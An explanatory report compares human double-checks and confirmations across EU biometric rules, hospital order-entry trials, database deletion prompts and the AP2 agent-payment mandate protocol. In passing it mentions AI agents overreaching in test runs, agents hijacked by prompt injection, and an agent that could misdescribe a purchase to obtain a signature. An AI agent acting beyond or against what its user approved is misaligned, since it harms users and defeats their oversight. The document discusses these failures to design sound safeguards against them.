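Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a double-check for remote biometric identification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* quotes the law's definition, which covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This would include a system that compares faces in security footage with a list of suspects, but not one that unlocks a phone when it recognizes the owner's face.

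Under Article 14(5), an organization using such a system may not act on a match or base a decision on it unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person requirement in Article 14(5) has a broad exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Article 5 restricts the police more tightly when they use such systems in real time in publicly accessible places, so for policing, Article 14(5) matters most in searches of recorded footage.

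The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the new date covers law enforcement systems, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for the whole category that includes remote biometric identification.

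The evidence from hospitals supports this rule only weakly. Comparing two faces is a different task from preparing a syringe, and the simulation with 43 pairs of nurses does suggest that a second person can catch some errors. A police force would also handle far fewer matches than a hospital handles doses, so its staff might take more care over each one. But the law's benefit depends on people checking "separately", which the nurses in Sydney almost never did, despite a detailed policy.

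The two officers also have a problem that the nurses did not, because both start from the match the system proposed, even if they never speak to each other. A false match from a good system is likely to be a close lookalike, since the system searches the database for the most similar face. Both officers may therefore make the same error for the same reason, so we can't multiply two one-in-ten chances of error to get one in a hundred.

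An organization could use software to reduce both problems. The program could hide the first officer's answer until the second had entered theirs, so their independence would not depend on following an instruction. It could also show each officer several similar faces without marking the system's choice, and ask which one, if any, is the person in the footage. Article 14(5) does not spell out either measure. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. At the Sydney hospital, the records for more than nine in ten of the doses that needed a double-check would have met a similar standard.

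The organization could also test its officers the way the researchers tested the nurses, by mixing known false matches in with the real ones and counting how many false ones both people miss.

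## Hospital orders: retyping who the order is for and stating why

Read-back helps when a nurse has misheard a doctor's order. If the doctor types the order into a computer instead, nobody can mishear it, but the doctor may have the wrong patient's record open.

Adelman (2023), a physician who studies patient safety at Columbia University, describes such an error. A resident, or doctor in training, meant to order methadone, a strong opioid, for a 35-year-old man but clicked on the wrong patient and ordered it for an elderly woman with bronchitis and an irregular heartbeat. A pharmacist approved the order and a trainee nurse gave the drug. Several hours later, staff found the woman unresponsive and moved her to intensive care.

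An electronic order both states a treatment and permits it, because the doctor names the drug and dose and then signs. The system ties the order to whichever record is open, so a doctor who has the wrong record open permits treatment for the wrong person. To help doctors notice this mistake, some hospitals make them restate who the order is for or state why the patient needs it.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

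Clinicians seldom report wrong-patient orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested that an average hospital had nine a year.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used a measure called retract-and-reorder. A program searches the hospital's records for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. For example, a doctor might order an antibiotic for Mr. Jones at 10:00, cancel it at 10:03 and order it for Mr. Johnson at 10:05. The doctor most likely meant to order it for Mr. Johnson the first time.

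To test the measure, the researchers phoned the clinicians soon after 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The others had innocent explanations. For example, a clinician might cancel a duplicate order and then happen to order the same thing for another patient.

*Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports that researchers estimated there were 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. About one clinician in six made the error at least once, and the researchers rated 166 of the errors as life-threatening.

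Nearly all of these were near misses, because the clinician noticed the error and corrected it within minutes. The measure cannot count an error like the methadone order, which nobody noticed in time. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) defends the use of near misses because they occur up to 100 times as often as errors that reach the patient, so a trial can collect enough of them, and because they have the same causes. Shared causes are plausible for the wrong click itself, but it is less certain that a safeguard works equally well on errors clinicians would have noticed anyway and on errors they would have missed.

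In the telephone interviews, interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. A clinician would open a second record to deal with a question about another patient, and then write the order there by mistake. Clicking on the name next to the intended one, which many people had assumed was the cause, explained only 10.6%. The interrupted clinicians knew whom they wanted to treat, and a reminder of the patient's identity has the best chance of working in that situation.

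### One click or three facts

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. They assigned each clinician to one of three groups:

| Group | Before ordering, the clinician had to | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, relative to no check (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Do nothing extra | 1 |
| Identity check | Look at the patient's name, sex and age, and click once | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
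| Re-entry | Type the patient's initials, sex and age | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

The click reduced the odds of an event by 16%, and re-entry reduced them by 41%. The intervals for the two estimates do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain re-entry's advantage. If about a quarter of the events were false alarms that neither check could affect, re-entry prevented roughly half of the real near misses.

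This is the best evidence so far that restating part of an action works better than clicking to confirm it. The researchers randomized many working clinicians and counted errors in real orders, whereas Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested online workers.

The trial doesn't show why re-entry worked better. The program may have caught the error. A doctor who has Mr. Jones in mind and types his initials and age into Mr. Johnson's record will produce a mismatch if the first initials or ages differ. Or looking for the initials may have made the doctor notice the wrong name. Re-entry also takes longer than a click, and some of the benefit may have come from the pause.

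Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session. A clinician who opened 50 ordering sessions in a shift would spend five and a half minutes on it.

Re-entry in this trial also restated only the patient's identity. It came before the order screen opened, so the clinician had not yet entered a drug or dose. It could catch an order for the wrong patient but not a mistake in the order itself. An interruption after re-entry could still cause an error.

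### A pilot, a pause and a photograph

An emergency department in the Bronx tried a similar check in late 2015. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. They could correct a typing error after one mismatch, but a second stopped them from continuing. Near misses fell 35% over eight weeks, from 6.125 a week to 4.

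The 35% figure is very uncertain because four events a week for eight weeks is only 32 events, and the pilot had no randomized comparison group. But the department's share of all near misses in the hospital system also fell, from 37% to 19%, which makes a systemwide improvement a less likely explanation.

In the pilot, doctors told the researchers that they often realized they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. If that was typical, requiring an answer mattered more than the program's comparison. The check added 6.2 seconds to a session at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who had become used to it.

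*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* also reports software faults. During testing, some orders went through without the check appearing. Another fault locked clinicians out of ordering for a patient for the rest of the visit if they had misidentified the patient. An authorization step that locks clinicians out could do more harm than the errors it prevents, since a patient may urgently need the next order.

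Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a check that required no typing. In five New York emergency departments, a box showed the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session, and clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming it. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. That drop was smaller than the 41% for re-entry in the randomized trial, but nearly twice the 16% for an immediate click. The comparison is loose because the hospitals and study designs differed, but it suggests, as Bravo-Lillo's experiments did, that part of the benefit of typing comes from the pause.

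Two years later, the rate of wrong-patient orders was still 24.8% lower than before. Clinicians looked at each box for 4.2 seconds on average and spent about 2.1 minutes per shift on the boxes, which works out to about 30 boxes per shift. Most of the benefit remained even though clinicians had many chances to become habituated. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the departments over the two years could have lowered or raised the error rate.

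Each box took little time, but most appeared when nothing was wrong. Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physician time, or roughly 1,300 boxes. Whether this is a good use of a doctor's time depends on how many unnoticed errors the boxes also prevent, a number that the retract-and-reorder measure can't provide.

Displaying a photograph of the patient may work as well without requiring clinicians to click or type anything. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2,558,746 orders in a Boston emergency department where staff had begun photographing patients at registration. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when the record displayed a photograph, compared with 186 when it did not. The cameras and accessories cost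 less than $1,600.

The raw reduction in the odds is 28%. Adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts raises it to 43%, which Salmasian and colleagues describe as larger than the effect of earlier interventions. That comparison deserves some caution because patients were not randomly assigned photographs. The sickest patients were less likely to have one, and less likely to be the subject of a wrong-patient order. Across the whole hospital, the adjusted reduction was 23%. The basic finding has some support from *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024), which found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system.

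If photographs work about as well as re-entry, then a good display can make a doctor notice an error, as restating the patient's identity can. Faces are harder to confuse than names in the same typeface, which can look much alike.

American guidance has moved in this direction. ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the federal office for health information technology, gives its highest evidence rating to displaying patients' photographs. It suggests re-entering the patient's initials or name before signing an order mainly for when photographs are unavailable. A check at signing would also cover interruptions during the ordering session, which the trial's check could miss. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain that the 2025 revision also strengthened the advice on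 scanning patients' wristband barcodes and added advice on biometric identification.

The revised guide dropped the 2016 edition's advice that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. A randomized trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders had found no reduction in wrong-patient errors from this limit, though it seems sensible if most errors follow an interruption. Weatherford and colleagues add that clinicians got around the limit in risky ways, such as using a colleague's login. A safeguard for AI agents that rests only on expert opinion could fail in the same way.

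The guide also recommends re-entry, distinctive names or both for newborn units. Hospitals used to register many newborns under names like "Babygirl Jackson". Twin girls could then have the same initials, sex and age, so a doctor could type all three correctly in the wrong twin's record. One unit instead based names on the mother's first name and added a number for twins, as in "1Wendysgirl" and "2Wendysgirl". The odds of a near miss fell by 36% in a before-and-after comparison.

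### Stating why

A doctor can also choose the right patient but the wrong drug, especially when two drug names are similar. Some hospitals use indication alerts, which prompt the doctor to enter the indication, meaning the condition the drug is meant to treat.

Suppose a doctor orders metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient whose electronic list of medical problems does not include diabetes. The program displays an alert with one or more conditions that metformin treats. The doctor can select a condition to add it to the patient's list, dismiss the alert, or cancel the order. A doctor who meant to order metronidazole, an antibiotic, may notice the mistake on seeing diabetes in the alert.

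A program could do little with the purpose field in the backups example. A hospital's program can do more because it can check the stated purpose against lists of what each drug treats and what each patient has. This check works best for drugs with only a few uses and would help little with a drug that doctors prescribe for dozens of conditions.

*Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) examined 127,458 indication alerts at a Chicago hospital and its clinics over almost six years. Prescribers abandoned the order after 2,410 of them. A program picked out 731 cases in which the same prescriber ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient within five minutes. Two clinicians reviewed the charts and counted a case as an error only if neither found a plausible reason for the original drug. They counted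 176 errors, or 1.4 per 1,000 alerts.

More than half of these errors (100) involved two versions of one drug, fluticasone and fluticasone nasal. Without them, the rate was about 0.6 per 1,000 alerts. The next most common confusion, with 16 cases, was between metoprolol, a heart drug, and metoclopramide, which treats nausea.

An alert about purpose can catch errors that nobody predicted. The 176 errors involved 39 pairs of names, and 36 of those pairs were missing from the most widely circulated list of confusable drug names. A warning based on that list would have missed the errors involving those 36 pairs, but asking what the drug was for caught them.

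The share of alerts that intercepted an error varied greatly by drug. For nitroprusside, which the hospital seldom used, 19 alerts intercepted 6 errors. For simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, 13,625 alerts intercepted 1. A prescriber who saw mostly alerts like those for simvastatin would have good reason to stop reading them.

Galanter and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether some prescribers would have caught the error without an alert. The number of errors that prescribers clicked past is also unknown. The same team had earlier found that indication alerts intercepted about one wrong-patient order per 4,000 alerts. The hospital had introduced the alerts to make its problem lists more complete, so intercepting errors was an added benefit, though both rates look low for the number of interruptions.

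Lambert and colleagues from both research groups later tested indication alerts at hospitals in New York and at a health system based in Chicago. In New York, the prescriber had to fill in a new field in the order form, while in Chicago a separate alert interrupted the order. The researchers compared the 33 weeks before the alerts with the 65 weeks after.

They counted two kinds of corrected error. A prescriber might abandon an order before signing it and then order the same drug for someone else, or sign it and then retract it. With the alerts, abandoned wrong-patient orders rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders that met the conditions for an alert. Orders abandoned in favor of a similar-sounding drug rose from 280 to 373. Lambert treats these increases as evidence of greater safety, because each abandoned order is an error the prescriber caught.

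But if the alerts were catching errors earlier, prescribers should have retracted fewer orders after signing them. Lambert had predicted a decrease in wrong-patient retractions and found none. Wrong-drug retractions did not drop when the alerts began, though they declined slowly afterwards. The alerts may have caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Or they may have led prescribers to abandon orders for other reasons, in ways that sometimes looked like corrected errors. The study had no randomized control group, and its data don't show which explanation is right. The pandemic also disrupted care at the New York hospitals during the study.

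The evidence for stating an order's purpose is therefore weaker than the evidence for re-entering the patient's identity, but it does show that stating the purpose can reveal an error that re-entering the identity cannot.

### Typing a name before deletion

Some software uses a form of re-entry for dangerous actions. Before deleting a database, for example, the user has to type its name. Someone who wants to delete "orders-test" but has opened "orders-live" may notice the difference while typing.

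The latest Cloudscape Design System guide (September 2026) applies this to AI agents and matches the user's effort to the risk. For a routine tool call, the user chooses how long the permission should last. For a single consequential action, such as releasing new software to customers, the user approves or rejects it. Reserving typed confirmation for irreversible actions should limit habituation, since users would type far less often than the clinicians in the hospital studies.

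The wording of the phrase matters because typing "orders-live" names what will be deleted, whereas typing "confirm" only takes longer than a click. The guide requires a matching phrase but doesn't specify that it must be the resource's name. For an action on several resources, it recommends a warning that lists them instead of typed confirmation. That is understandable, since typing 40 names would be tedious, but people can easily overlook an unwanted item in a long list.

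One example in the guide resembles an indication alert. A user asks an agent to remove "the staging databases we stopped using", and the agent finds three with no connections for 30 days. A warning in the permission box says that other services still point to two of them. This conflicts with the user's stated reason for deleting them, just as a missing diabetes diagnosis conflicts with an order for metformin. A program could check for such conflicts if it has reliable data on what is in use.

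The guide cites no trial of typed confirmation. The hospital trial is relevant, but it did not involve an agent, and several of its features may not apply to AI systems.

Most of the doctors' errors came from interruptions, so they already had a patient in mind and could compare that answer with the screen when the system asked who the patient was. When an agent chooses which database to delete, the user may first see the database's name in the permission box. Typing the name is then only copying, because the user has no earlier intention to check it against. It might work better if the program asked "Which database do you want to delete?" before showing the agent's choice, and then compared the two. This would be closer to the independent double-check that nurses are supposed to perform. It would also be more tedious, and it would be useless if the user had delegated the choice because they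 did not know the names.

The object also needs a distinctive name. Databases called "orders-1" and "orders-2" are easy to confuse, much like newborn twins in hospital orders, and a user can accurately type the name of the wrong one.

Before a hospital order takes effect, the clinician usually has some minutes to retract it, and a pharmacist and a nurse may question it, although they did not in the methadone case. An AI agent can delete a database within seconds of approval, so a typed confirmation may be the last chance to stop the error. The benefit of the confirmation is also harder to measure in such cases, because nobody can retract a permanent deletion. For reversible actions, a company could adapt retract-and-reorder to its own logs by counting how often a user undoes an agent's action and then has the agent do the same thing to a different object.

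Errors may also be much more common with agents, which would make each confirmation more worthwhile. The departments in Green's study started with 2 wrong-patient orders per 1,000, whereas agents overreached in about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' test runs. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, but even at 2%, a check that caught the same proportion of errors as Green's would need about a tenth as many prompts for each error it prevented. It probably wouldn't catch the same proportion, though, because a user who has delegated a task may know much less about the right answer than a doctor knows about a patient.

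## Payments: signing what an agent may buy

An online payment needs to be tied to what the customer approved. Otherwise a customer could approve €80 for a garden center and lose €800 to someone else. European law already requires this tie for many online payments. Google and Mastercard have designed signed records that extend the idea to purchases by AI agents, including those made while the customer is away.

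### Amount and payee

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this tie dynamic linking. It builds on strong customer authentication, in which payers identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code, which the bank or other payment provider may accept only once.

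Under Article 5, the provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes it invalid. The provider must also protect the displayed details from tampering. If €80 becomes €800 after the payer has approved the payment, the code no longer matches and the payment should fail.

Dynamic linking doesn't cover the goods. The customer sees "€80" and the name of the garden center, but the code would be equally valid for a hedge trimmer or a crate of tulip bulbs. This hardly matters to someone who has just filled the basket themselves, but it matters much more if an agent filled it.

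Many payments go through without this step. Providers may waive strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. They may also waive it for payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee.

Another exemption covers payments that the provider's monitoring rates as low-risk. To use it, the provider has to keep its fraud rate at or below a reference level and have its figures audited every year. Designers of AI agents could similarly drop a permission prompt only while the measured error rate for that kind of action stays low. But a fraud rate doesn't show how many payers noticed a wrong amount or payee, so it isn't enough to judge how well the display works.

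Article 5 was still in force in its original wording in early December 2026, but the law around it is changing. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that a new Payment Services Regulation will harmonize rules including those on strong authentication. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee backed the text on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14.

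The reform also addresses a fraud that dynamic linking cannot prevent, in which someone posing as the bank talks a customer into approving a payment whose amount and payee are displayed correctly. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that banks would have to refund such customers, with conditions, even though they approved the payment. Banks would also have to compare the payee's name with the account number on every transfer, which may catch some wrong payees before the money leaves.

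### Five roles and two mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open specification for the signed records an agent presents when it buys something. As AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains, existing payment systems assume a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent does the buying, the merchant cannot tell from the payment alone whether the customer authorized that purchase.

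The current version, 0.2, divides the work among five roles. One company may play several of them.

| Role | Example | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | A chatbot that can shop | Finds the product, drafts the mandates and makes the purchase |
| Trusted Surface | A phone's operating system or a wallet app | Shows the mandates to the user, obtains consent and creates the signed versions |
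| Credential Provider | A digital wallet | Releases a payment token if the agent has permission to pay |
| Merchant | An online shop | Signs the checkout and completes it if the agent has permission to buy those items |
| Merchant Payment Processor | The shop's card processor | Confirms that the token is for this checkout, then processes the payment |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom, and with which card or account. It goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, if there is one, the card network.

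Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorizes one specific transaction. An open mandate sets limits, which AP2 calls constraints, and the agent may later fill in a transaction that fits them. The 2025 version instead had Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, and many descriptions of AP2 still use those names. Very roughly, the Intent Mandate became an open mandate and the Cart Mandate became a closed Checkout Mandate.

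AP2 relies on two standard cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a value computed from a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. A hash is a short value computed from a record, and even a small change to the record produces a different hash. A mandate can therefore refer to one exact checkout by including its hash.

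The specification assumes that current methods cannot prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes over its behavior. It therefore treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker and requires all verification to run in deterministic code, which is ordinary program code that always gives the same output for the same input. A merchant may use a language model to chat with shopping agents, but not to decide whether a mandate is valid.

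For the same reason, a language model must not run the Trusted Surface, the screen on which the user consents. The Trusted Surface is a trusted display, meaning a screen that ordinary code generates from the real action and that the agent cannot write to. Without it, an agent could describe one purchase in the chat and obtain a signature for another.

The separation is incomplete because the agent still supplies the content. In an example request for a $150 rabbit in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent sends the wallet two objects, one with the text for the confirmation screen and one with the mandates. The two match in the example, but the wallet should make sure they always do or, better, generate the screen from the mandates.

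### Buying the shoe with the user present

AP2's documentation uses the example of a limited-edition sneaker, the SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold in a women's size 9, which costs $199 at a shop called Demo Merchant. If the user is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks for the shoe. The agent puts it in a cart at Demo Merchant, which signs a checkout listing the item, the price and the total.
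2. The agent picks one of the user's cards, drafts closed Checkout and Payment Mandates for this checkout, and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface displays them. The user consents and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
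5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Demo Merchant. The shop confirms that the mandate matches the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate and the token belong to this checkout. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the hash of the signed checkout. If the shop changes the price to $209 after the user has signed, the new checkout has a different hash, so the old Checkout Mandate fails. Someone who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it for another purchase, because it contains the hash of this checkout.

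This extends dynamic linking to cover the goods. The user approves an amount, a payee and a particular shoe, and changing any of them invalidates the approval. But according to AP2, an ordinary checkout page can often be enough when the user is there to approve the final checkout. The protocol is more useful when the user is absent.

### Buying the shoe with the user absent

Now suppose that the shoe isn't on sale yet and the user doesn't want to wait. The agent has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user has to approve this and authenticate. The Trusted Surface then creates open mandates with these limits:

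| Limit | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Item | SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, identified by a product code |
| Quantity | 1 |
| Merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Price | At most $200 |
| Expiry | One hour after the mandate is issued |
| Who may use it | The agent that holds a particular key |

The user can now leave. When the shoe becomes available, Demo Merchant signs a checkout for $199. The agent fills in closed mandates for that checkout, signs them with its own key, and presents them with the open ones. In the specification's example, this all happens within 19 seconds of the user's approval.

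Each verifier checks the signatures and then compares the closed mandate with the limits. Demo Merchant checks the item, the quantity and its own name, and that the hash belongs to its latest checkout. The credential provider checks the price limit and the payee, as does the card network if one is involved. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout and to the open Checkout Mandate that the user approved.

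A checkout at $205 fails, and so does one for the same shoe in a size 8, which has a different product code. A checkout at another shop fails even if the price is $150. An otherwise valid checkout at Demo Merchant also fails if it happens two hours later.

Splitting the limits between two mandates also protects the user's bargaining position. The $200 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see. A merchant that knew the limit might charge the full $200.

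A purchase of several items is a little harder to check. AP2 gives the example of a mandate for one pair of shoes, in either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A checkout with only shoes should fail, whether it contains one pair or both. The specification suggests solving this as a maximum-flow problem. Let qᵢ be the quantity that line i of the mandate requires and cⱼ the quantity of product j in the checkout. The program assigns as many units as it can to lines that accept them, without exceeding qᵢ for any line or cⱼ for any product. The checkout passes only if the number of units assigned equals both the sum of the qᵢ and the sum of the cⱼ, so that nothing is missing or left over. For red shoes plus blue shoes, both sums are 2, but the program can assign only one unit because no line accepts a second pair of shoes.

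Version 0.2 defines ten kinds of constraint. Besides those in the shoe example, they include a range of dates, a list of permitted cards and a total budget for repeated purchases. Developers can add others if they specify exactly how a program should evaluate them. A verifier that encounters a constraint it doesn't recognize must treat it as failed, which is safer because ignoring an unknown limit would give the agent more freedom than the user granted. The verifier can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the final checkout directly. A new constraint is therefore of little use until merchants and wallets support it.

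Constraints also need consistent units. The specification defines the price limit in cents, so the shoe's $200 limit appears as 20000. But another example in the same documentation writes a limit as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would allow a hundred times what the user had approved, and checking the signature would not reveal the error. The inconsistency is probably just a slip in a draft standard and is easy to fix.

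The protection against using a mandate twice is weaker than the other protections. An agent that has presented one closed mandate must not present another under the same open mandate unless it receives a signed rejection. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but they are not required to. The specification suggests putting the agent's key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing, so that the rule would not depend on the agent following it. The grant that Wu and colleagues proposed is stricter because the system that executes the action accepts it only once.

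AP2 also allows broader mandates than the one for the shoe, including mandates for repeated purchases. Its documentation gives the example of a monthly payment that can recur twelve times. Such a mandate is closer to the "always allow" button, though the user can still restrict the payee and set a budget. The specification recommends that mandates have the shortest workable expiry and that agents give users a way to manage the active ones.

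### Who vouches for the signature

A verifier needs a reason to trust the key behind a signature, and AP2 offers two arrangements for this. In one, the company that supplies the agent runs the Trusted Surface and signs on the user's behalf. In the other, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential in advance, and the user's wallet signs with the key tied to that credential.

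The shoe example uses the first arrangement. The key that signs the open mandates is named "agent-provider-key-1", so the "user-signed" mandate is a statement by the agent's supplier that the user consented. This arrangement is simple to set up, but every merchant and wallet has to decide which suppliers to trust. It is also awkward in a dispute between the user and the supplier, because the supplier produced the main evidence.

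Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, an open specification developed with Google and introduced in 2026, builds on the second arrangement. It links three signed records in a chain. The card issuer signs a credential for the cardholder, the cardholder signs what the agent may do, and the agent signs what it did. A merchant or card network can follow the chain from the purchase back to a customer the issuer has identified, without trusting the agent's supplier.

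What this adds is mostly evidence of who gave the permission. AP2 0.2 can produce a similar chain through its own issuer credentials, so the two designs overlap a good deal. Despite the name, Verifiable Intent records only the intent that the cardholder signed. (AP2 also lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles, which invites confusion.)

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on common standards for agents. Google has donated AP2 to the alliance, where two working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, are continuing the specification work. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the same effort. As of early December 2026, the published version of AP2 was still 0.2.

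AP2 is available to businesses, but it is hard to tell how much they use it. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through AI systems, includes AP2 as an optional extension, described in *AP2 Mandates*. In the version dated August 25, 2026, mandates apply only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support them. Google's documentation says that merchants can use the commerce protocol to sell through its AI Mode and Gemini. It recommends adding AP2 for purchases made in the user's absence, which it describes as something for "the near future".

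There is also some software from other companies, such as FARIGATE, which documents a product that checks version 0.2 mandates before a payment goes ahead. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment providers. There seem to be no public figures on how many real purchases have used a mandate, or how many a verifier has refused.

### Whether the user wanted what they signed

All of these checks start from a mandate that the agent wrote. The specification has the agent draft it "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", and leaves the method out of scope. If the agent misunderstands the request and the user signs anyway, every later check will pass. Wu and colleagues conceded that any binding has this limit, since the signature proves what the user approved, which may not be what they wanted.

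Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, makes a related objection, that "a valid credential doesn't automatically mean a valid decision". Its example is an agent told to find a flight for less than €500. A €480 flight with a night in an airport would meet the limit but annoy most travelers.

In a similar case from AP2's documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard constraints can express the number of tickets and the budget but not "close to the main stage", so the agent has to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets. If the agent misreads the seating plan, the list will be wrong, but the merchant will still correctly confirm that the tickets are on it.

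According to the documentation, transactions rest on signed proof of intent, which is meant to prevent hallucinated purchases. I think this only partly solves the problem. The signed proof stops an agent from adding a second pair of shoes after the user signs, but it cannot stop an error in what the user has already signed.

AP2 gives the user a chance to notice a mistake, since the agent has to repeat the purchase back before the user leaves. This resembles the readback in air traffic control, with the user as the controller. Shoppers usually know what they asked for, so a person who wears a size 9 can catch a mandate for a size 8.

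That only helps if the screen shows the size. In the example's open mandate, the item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size appears only at the end of the product code, as "womens_9_0". If a Trusted Surface displayed the title but hid the code, the user couldn't see a wrong size, and the signature would look the same. The specification requires the surface to obtain informed consent, but its data fields don't guarantee that the details people care about will be readable.

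No published user study appears to have tested AP2 mandates, so nobody knows how often people would catch such errors, or how much the protocol helps a user whose agent has misunderstood them. A study could plant a wrong size, date or quantity in some mandates and count how many people sign the faulty ones. It could also compare having people read the agent's draft with having them enter the size and price limit themselves, since in hospitals retyping the patient's details worked better than a click.

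The better reply to the objection is that constraints limit the damage. Even if the agent has been hijacked, a verifier that enforces the shoe mandate will let it spend at most $200, at one shop, on one product, within the hour. The limits also cap the cost of a misunderstanding that the user fails to spot. How much this helps depends on the purchase. With the shoes, the worst likely outcome is having to return a pair that doesn't fit, which the example checkout allows for 30 days. With a nonrefundable flight for €480, a €500 limit protects the traveler only from losing more than that, so they could still lose the whole fare.

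Tighter constraints reduce the possible loss but leave the agent less to do. A user who names the product, the shop and the highest price has made most of the decisions. Someone who wants the agent to choose among hundreds of flights has to sign looser constraints, which are the most likely to let a misunderstanding through. People who write standing rules for everyday actions face the same trade-off.

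### Who bears the loss

The other reply is that mandates make disputes easier to settle. After a purchase goes wrong, the card network can combine the two mandates and the two receipts, recompute the hashes, and see what the user approved and what the agent bought. Today it might have only a payment record and the customer's word.

This evidence can favor either side. If the agent bought two pairs on a mandate for one, the record supports the customer and shows which verifier let the purchase through. If the agent wrote the wrong size in the mandate and the customer signed it, the record supports the merchant, who delivered exactly what the mandate listed. The customer may have a fair complaint against the agent's supplier, but the required fields of a mandate don't include the original request, so the mandate alone can't show that the agent misread it. Storing the request with the mandate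 would help, but it would reduce privacy, which is one of the protocol's stated reasons for limiting what each party sees.

AP2 aims to supply evidence and leaves liability to payment networks and the law, which were built around people approving individual payments. Article 5 ties an authentication code to a specific amount, but someone who signs a mandate for "up to $200" has not agreed to a specific amount. The regulation lets a cardholder authenticate an exact sum for the bank to block in advance, so blocking $200 might solve this if regulators accepted it. AP2 also lets the bank or another party demand a further check from the user. That may satisfy the law, but the user would then have to take part in a purchase they wanted to be absent for.

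The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that payment providers still have to work out whether they can ensure that an agent's payments follow the payer's instructions. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the British government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized transactions need to change for payments by agents.

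## Tool calls: tying an approval to the exact operation

A mandate can name a product, a shop and a price limit because most purchases have the same parts. An agent's other tool calls vary more. One may send an email and another delete a folder, and each tool has its own arguments. A program therefore needs a general way to check that the call about to run is the one the user approved.

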